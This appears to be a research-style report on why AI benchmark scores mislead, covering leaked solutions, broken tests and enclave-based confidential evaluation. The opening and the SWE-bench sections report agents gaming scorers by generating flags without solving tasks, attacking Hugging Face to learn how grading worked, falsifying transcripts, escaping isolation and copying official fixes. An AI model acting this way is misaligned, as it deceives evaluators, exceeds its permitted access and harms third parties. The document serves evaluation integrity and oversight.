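The trouble began because ExploitGym unintentionally included tasks whose flaws could not be exploited. Agents given these tasks looked for another way to get a passing score, and within hours of making contact they had worked out how to generate the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so a generated flag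 would have counted as a success.

Any average score from these runs would be hard to interpret, even without the false flags. An evaluator who calculates a margin of error from the number of runs assumes that they are independent. If each pair of runs has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ runs contain only as much information about the average as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,200 runs and a correlation of just 0.05, that is about 20. Nobody has published the actual correlation, but hundreds of agents that share their discoveries could easily exceed this value.

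Agents also falsified a small part of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. A hash chain would not have prevented this, because it protects an entry only after the host has written it. The host would need a second record of what happened, taken somewhere the agent cannot reach.

Anthropic argues that its own incidents were quite different because OpenAI's models escaped isolation by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, whereas Claude used a path that someone had left open. The difference matters for prevention, since a connection test would have revealed the open path but probably not the unknown flaw. It matters less to someone reading the scores, because in both cases the testers would have described their conditions incorrectly, in good faith.

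### Images that contained the answers

An agent may not need a network to find the answer if it is already in the container. For each problem in SWE-bench, the agent gets an image with a real software project's code from before the developers fixed a certain bug, and has to fix the bug itself. These projects use Git, a program that stores every version of the code. In 2025, users discovered that some images also held later versions, including the developers' fix, and that some agents had looked it up.

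The benchmark's maintainers had tried to strip out the later versions, but their code did not remove everything. They released new images and said that the flaw had affected only a small fraction of runs. They had weak evidence for this, because at the time they had made only a quick search and had no automatic way to check old runs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same kind of leak then appeared in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks.

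Several groups have removed the later versions and retested models to measure how much such leaks raised scores. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) retested eight models on 300 problems from SWE-bench-Multilingual. The software that built the images had removed later versions from the Python projects but not from those in other languages. None of the eight models scored higher after the fix. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found that the leak had raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro by up to 6.9 points.

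A leak can change which model ranks first, because models' scores drop by different amounts without it. If Opus 4.7 had led Qwen 3.6-flash by 5 points on the faulty images, it would have trailed by 1 point on the clean ones.

Open network access can inflate scores even more. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied official solutions from GitHub, where the projects publish their code, on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them again. The other 114 make up 15.6% of the benchmark. Part of that loss may be due to chance, but chance alone would also have turned some failures into successes. In a separate repair project that Dan and colleagues cite, blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

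*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a container image that included both the official fix and the hidden tests. The agent ran the tests, then confirmed that its files matched the fix byte for byte. Its patch was correct, so scoring it could not reveal that the agent had not worked out the repair itself. That was clear only from the transcript.

Checking a digest or signature would not have caught any of this, because the files were the ones the benchmark's makers had published. Every laboratory that checked its copy got the same leak, so two laboratories could agree closely on a score and both be wrong. Recording the digest does help afterwards, because the faulty and cleaned images have the same task names and readers can use the digest to tell which ones a score came from.

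Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup that keeps the older benchmark but uses only the 484 of its 500 problems that work reliably on Epoch's machines, removes later versions and blocks network access.

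The revised SWE-Bench Pro lets agents connect only to the model they run on, and it tests their changes in a fresh container. The original software ran its tests in the sandbox that the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a simple script could get full marks there without fixing anything, by tampering with a program that the scorer relied on. Some real agents had falsified software components in a similar way when the network was closed.

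### Tests that rejected correct answers

The test itself can be wrong even when the image is clean and the network is closed. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to exclude such faults. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Its second audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), covered 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

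They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 audited problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One of these required a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a correct repair with any other name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for things that were not requested in the description. In one case the developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three although the agent was told about only one.

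OpenAI deliberately chose problems that its model struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved every other problem but none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which was 2.7 points lower but would have looked as if it left nearly a fifth of the test unsolved.

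Some models solved problems that should have been almost impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to check for memorized material. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks. OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to scores. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

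It withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, forming their own view before they saw the automated analysis, and this review judged 249 to be broken. The other 445 tasks did not get the same scrutiny, so the true share may be higher.

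Some broken tasks reject correct work and others accept incomplete work, so adding 30 points to every score would be a mistake. Accepting incomplete work was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that failed them all could score at most 70%, so at least 10 of the top model's 80.3 points must have come from tasks that OpenAI considers unsound.

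Errors of this kind had already distorted the older benchmark's leaderboards. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found wrong repairs that had passed because the tests were too weak. The grading software had also mistakenly recorded 79 failed repairs as passes on SWE-bench Verified and 64 on a smaller version called Lite.

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and discarded 89. Together, these make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. Most of the team works at Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark. The two figures measure different things, because many of the repairs were small. In 223 tasks, the only individual change was to the files used for grading, for example to stop the scorer from running unrelated tests.

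The container image for one discarded task lacked software that a test needed, so the test was skipped and the scorer counted it as a failure. No agent could have passed, however good its repair was, and every new container started from that image would have given the same result.

The repair work took 23 engineers 404 hours. After they corrected a task's instructions in response to an audit, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official fix tried to solve it from the new text alone. They kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% with the network closed. Scale AI has an interest in keeping its benchmark in use, but such a high score would be hard to explain if many tasks still rejected correct answers. The score does not show how much the model remembered from training. It also leaves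 little room to compare the best models, so the researchers added a separate set of 51 hard tasks, on which the systems they tested scored from 52.9% to 98.0%.

### Llama 4 and the wrong version

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 and advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for one of its models, Maverick, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta's announcement used that phrase, but people who saw only the ranking could easily assume that they could download the second-place model.

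LMArena then tested the version that Meta had released, which came 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer, and it changed its own rules for model providers. The votes for the experimental version were probably real, and the score may have described that version accurately. The problem was that the tested model was identified by its name instead of by a digest. Meta published Maverick's weights, so it could have listed the hashes of the tested files next to the score.

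### How often such failures happen

Nobody knows how common these failures are. In Anthropic's first review, six runs ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500. That figure doesn't measure how often its controls failed, because it counts only break-ins, and the six runs came from a few faulty environments. The share of environments with an unintended connection could have been much higher.

Which incidents get published depends on who looks for them. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported a separate incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. An initial scan by METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked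 outsiders during METR's evaluations. A company that has not searched its transcripts may have missed incidents, so its lack of disclosures is not evidence that its tests were sound.

Investigators can also miss things when they do look. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and a small part of the agents' communication was missing from the data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to models. It acknowledges that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

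METR has since argued for fuller investigations. According to The Decoder, these would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. Investigating one incident this way could take weeks or months. It would explain that incident much better, but would not show how many similar ones had gone unnoticed. To estimate that, someone would have to check the settings, images and transcripts of a random sample of evaluations, including those that nobody had complained about. The benchmark audits come closest because they give the share of tasks that were faulty. But they covered famous benchmarks that already looked suspicious, so the same share may not hold elsewhere.

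Outsiders could draw such a sample only with much better access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that both companies have promised to let outside experts work inside them, but the arrangement is voluntary and the companies keep considerable control over what the experts see. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers access comparable to that of its own staff, with exceptions that include customer data and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

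## Pilots that add hardware proof of what ran

Even an expert with an employee's access has to rely on machines that the company administers to see its tests. Even if the image is signed, an administrator can read the test questions, swap the image or misreport the score. Since 2024, a few organisations have tried to prevent this by using processors that encrypt memory and sign statements about the software they have loaded.

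### Remote attestation, step by step

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware shields from the people who run the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. According to *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), early enclaves protected a single process, while newer kinds such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which leaves more room for AI models. NVIDIA's H100 graphics card can be part of such an enclave.

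A laboratory in another country can't see whether the machine has an enclave, or what runs in it. Remote attestation is a way to check from a distance. It works roughly as follows, according to Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*:

1. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each processor, which derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
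2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. The result is called the measurement.
3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys for receiving secrets.
4. The laboratory sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains this number, the measurement and the enclave's new public key.
5. The laboratory checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
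6. If everything matches, the laboratory releases its test questions, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them. The model owner makes the same checks before releasing the weights.

The hashes can form a chain like the one for logs, so a change to any layer changes the measurement $m$. If $\sigma$ is the signature, $vk$ the processor's public key, $pk$ the enclave's public key and $t$ the random number in the report, each party releases its secrets only if

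$$\mathrm{Verify}_{vk}(\sigma, (m, pk, t)) = \text{true}, \qquad m = m^*, \qquad t = t_{\text{sent}}$$

where $m^*$ is the expected measurement. The last condition stops the host from reusing an old report. Because the report also contains $pk$, the host can't show a report from a genuine enclave and then receive the questions on some other machine.

To know $m^*$, somebody has to rebuild the software from public source code and get identical files. Ordinary container images seldom allow this, so developers of enclave software have to design for it. The laboratory can rebuild the software itself or rely on others, and one honest rebuilder who publishes a different value is enough to expose a substitution. Only the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers, because they are closed-source.

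### What Confidential Containers add

The measurement of a virtual machine doesn't automatically cover a container that starts inside it later. Confidential Containers, an open-source project for Kubernetes, deals with this through a policy file. It runs containers in Kata virtual machines, which in this case are enclaves. The policy lists what the host may start there:

- the hashes that identify each image
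- the start-up command and environment variables
- the folders and disks that each container may mount

The host passes a hash of the policy to the processor when the virtual machine starts. The processor includes that hash in its signed reports, and nobody can change it while the machine runs. A small program inside the enclave, called the agent, checks that the policy matches the hash and then refuses any request from the host that the policy doesn't allow. The policy can also forbid the host from opening a command line in the container. A dishonest host could supply a looser policy, but the report would then contain a different hash, so the owner and the laboratory would withhold their keys.

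This would fix some settings that an image's digest leaves open. If an operator added a cautious system prompt to the start-up command, the policy would no longer match. The check would not cover a prompt that the program fetched over the network after starting, unless the program itself verified it.

Attestation doesn't stop a program in an enclave from sending data out either, as Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, so users have to verify what the software does as well as which software it is. For agents that need the internet, they built a system that records what each disclosure contains, who receives it and why, before the data leave. It made the tasks in one agent benchmark take 0.44% longer. A laboratory could use such a record to find out whether an agent had passed on test questions, though only afterwards.

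### GPT-2 and five rows of biology

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried an enclave for AI evaluation in 2024 with Anthropic and staff from the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a confidential container on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model, as a stand-in for its own. The Institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers.

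Each organisation first uploaded a mock version of its asset, with the right format but invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write the evaluation code and submitted it, with rules for who would receive the results. Staff at both organisations read and approved the code. The organisations then sent the real files to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the code, returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

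The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say only that the run took "under two hours". Either way, the steps done by people took most of the time. The team had also planned to assess how long each organisation needed to approve taking part, but reported no figure. For a large company, approval could take far more than half an hour.

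OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 test did not reach the main goal, which was for two organisations to protect assets that were actually confidential. Neither side would have lost anything if the enclave had leaked. The pilot also did not protect the evaluation code, which Anthropic could read, or the model's architecture, which the researcher could see in full.

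### Gemini and questions Google had not seen

Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets on 27 August 2026. Two evaluators separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had released a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing that started in January 2026, used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

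The enclave ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and one H100. OpenMined's software, PySyft, collected the files and ran code only after both parties approved it. The party that started the enclave could switch it off but had no other special rights.

Both sides also wanted to keep some of their code secret, because the code that runs a model can reveal its architecture and an evaluator's code can reveal its methods. OpenMined lets each party black out parts of its code. A program called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as matrix addition. None of these functions can send data over a network, so the other party can approve the code without reading all of it. This protects the questions better than the result, because hidden code could still make the answers more cautious by building a filter or even a second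 model using only the allowed arithmetic.

According to OpenMined, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. AVERI decrypted the answers, and its staff graded them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The pilot is evidence that such a test is possible, but no score was published for the model, so outsiders learned nothing from it about how safe Gemini is.

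The partners also did not publish what the pilot cost. Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% extra computing, but did not measure this in the pilot. They say that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, as in 2024. AVERI took no payment for the work, according to its director, Miles Brundage, although it accepts free model access from Google DeepMind and other developers.

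The technical report is open about three weaknesses:

- Gemini's code relied on Google's own implementations of some functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect or restrict all the code, and it accepted this.
- Outsiders can read the source of the enclave's operating system but can't rebuild it exactly, because each build requires private signing keys.
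- Google's services signed and verified the attestation report.

These weaknesses matter more together than separately. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud provider, and here the cloud provider also owned the model and had the most to gain from reading the questions. The announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is true if the unread code worked as intended and Google's verification service reported accurately. There is no sign that either failed, but AVERI had to take both partly on trust. It would have had to take much less on trust if the same test had run on another company's cloud with an independent verifier.

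The technical report also describes no check that the weights in the enclave were those behind Google's public service.

### A prototype that signs the score

In AVERI's run, the hardware protection ended at the answers, and the grading took place elsewhere. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that puts the grading inside as well. The enclave hashes the model $M$, the audit code $AC$ and the audit dataset $AD$, runs the audit and produces a single result $R$. The processor then signs a statement that ties the three hashes to the result:

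$$A_{M,\,AC,\,AD \to R}$$

A public log stores the statement, so anyone can later confirm that the score came from this model and this test without seeing the model or the test. In the same design, an enclave that serves the model to customers checks that its weights have the audited hash and attaches a signed statement to each answer. If a company used this design, its customers would know whether they were getting the model that the laboratory had tested.

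The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, compressed to four bits each, on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. These had no graphics card, so the model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics card. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on the graphics card. Most of the 48-fold difference in cost therefore came from using ordinary processors, and enclaves with graphics cards would avoid much of it. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the sixteen-bit version.

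### Access to a model's internals

Evaluators who can only send prompts and read answers have black-box access to a model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is meant to let evaluators study a model's internal calculations without being able to copy the model. The proposal combines an enclave, a standard interface that gives out signals for analysis but no raw weights, and a controlled exit that limits how much information can leave.

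If the exit lets out 100 megabytes a day, copying a model with 744 billion weights at one byte each would take more than 20 years. But activations can also reveal trade secrets, so the limit has to depend on what the data contain as well as on their size. According to the proposal, the enclave technology is ready for production, but developers still have to build and test the interface.

McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report a trial of part of this approach in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, on eight graphics cards in an enclave and recorded its activations with a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. The enclave slowed the model by 33% with the tool attached and by about 7% in ordinary use. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service, so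 they have an interest in good results.

The tool causes the extra delay by turning off a recording feature of the graphics card. The card normally records the hundreds of operations needed for one token and replays them after a single instruction from the main processor. The tool turns this off because it has to interrupt the operations to copy the activations. The processor must then send every instruction separately, and in an enclave each one crosses an encrypted link.

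The 33% figure comes from comparing two slow runs, one with an enclave and one without. In another set of measurements, ordinary use without an enclave took 0.445 seconds. The tool raised this to 1.567 seconds without encryption and 2.168 seconds with the enclave, almost five times as long as ordinary use. That may be acceptable for an audit that takes weeks, and McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning the recording off only for the layers under study.

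*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. Demand for such systems may grow because an Illinois law will require large AI developers to commission independent audits starting in 2028.

### Proofs that need no special chip

Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, and they rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies them to evaluation. The model's owner converts the model into a circuit, a long list of elementary arithmetic steps. For each question $x$, the owner then produces a proof $\pi$ that a model whose weights $W$ have the hash $H(W)$ gives the answer $y$. Anyone can verify $\pi$ quickly.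 A further proof can combine these results into a score without publishing the individual answers.

The proofs take a lot of computation to make. South and colleagues demonstrated them on small models, up to nanoGPT, a language model that imitates GPT-2, and Schnabl and colleagues (2025) still described the method as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. A language model needs a separate proof for every token. A test with 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would require 200,000 proofs, and if each proof took a minute, one machine would need 139 days. Many machines can share the work, because the owner can run the model first and prove the answers later.

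A laboratory can also save money by demanding proofs for only some answers. If a provider used another model for 10% of its answers, the probability that $k$ random challenges would catch at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.9^k$$

which is 96% for 30 challenges. The provider must not know beforehand which answers the laboratory will choose, and the check has to allow for small rounding differences.

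The table compares the largest model in each demonstration.

| Demonstration | Model | Protection | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | Enclave with an H100 | 28 minutes, mostly for review and approval |
| OpenMined, Google and two evaluators, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Enclave with an H100 | Not published |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Enclave without a graphics card | 2.2 times the cost without the enclave |
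| Pour Demain | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion weights | Enclave with eight graphics cards | 33% slower while recording activations |
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | Zero-knowledge proofs | One proof per token |

Zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of compute, and they also expose the test questions to the model's owner, who has to run the model on them to make the proof. The method suits a public test of a secret model, but it doesn't solve the mutual privacy problem, in which both sides have something to hide. Enclaves can protect both the model and the questions, so they are probably the better choice for secret tests even if proofs come to need much less compute.

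### Trust in the chip maker and the data centre

Enclaves leave the laboratory dependent on the chip maker. If the secrets in a chip leak, or the maker mishandles the keys for its certificates, someone could sign false reports that look genuine. Trask and colleagues reply that cheating would normally require the cloud provider and the chip maker to work together. They add that the maker's closed firmware is the same for every customer, so an operator can't alter it to target one victim. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could target a single laboratory, but they don't rule out a flaw that affects every customer.

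Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several makers, so that readers can choose which one to believe. But each enclave is another place from which the weights or questions could leak. If three kinds of enclave each had an independent 5% chance of being broken, the chance that all three reports were unreliable would be about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one enclave leaked would be 14%. Repetition therefore makes more sense for a public test on an open model than for a test with secret questions or weights.

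Physical attacks are a more practical worry. In 2025, researchers reported several attacks that require physical access to the server, for instance to tamper with the connection between the processor and its memory. Some could recover protected data or the keys that sign attestation reports, which weakens the claim by Trask and colleagues that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against such attacks.

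The report includes the firmware version, so the laboratory can refuse machines with known flaws. That helps only once somebody has found the flaw and the maker can fix it, and an update can't undo an earlier leak of the questions. A better defence is to choose a data centre whose staff have no stake in the result and to control who can enter it. The Gemini pilot lacked this defence because the model's owner also ran the data centre.

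### A genuine run of a bad test

If a benchmark's tests reject correct answers or its image contains the solutions, the processor would still sign the report, and attestation would prove only that the enclave ran those files. Shiina and colleagues explain that the measurements cover the initial software and configuration. A program that changed its files or memory later would not automatically trigger anything unless the approved software kept checking for such changes. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its own test environment, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once, but that would depend on such checks.

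No security technology can judge whether a test question is good. Enclaves do remove one cause of bad tests, because an evaluator can test a model on questions its owner has never seen and keep them secret for testing the next model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that this secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train a model to do badly, or behave safely, only on particular test tasks.

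An enclave also helps the evaluator detect hidden repeat runs. An operator can start any number of enclaves, but each new one lacks the questions until the evaluator releases them again. If the approved code runs the test once and then shuts down, the evaluator can count the runs by counting how often it released the questions. Readers still depend on the evaluator to publish that number, including the runs whose scores it didn't use.
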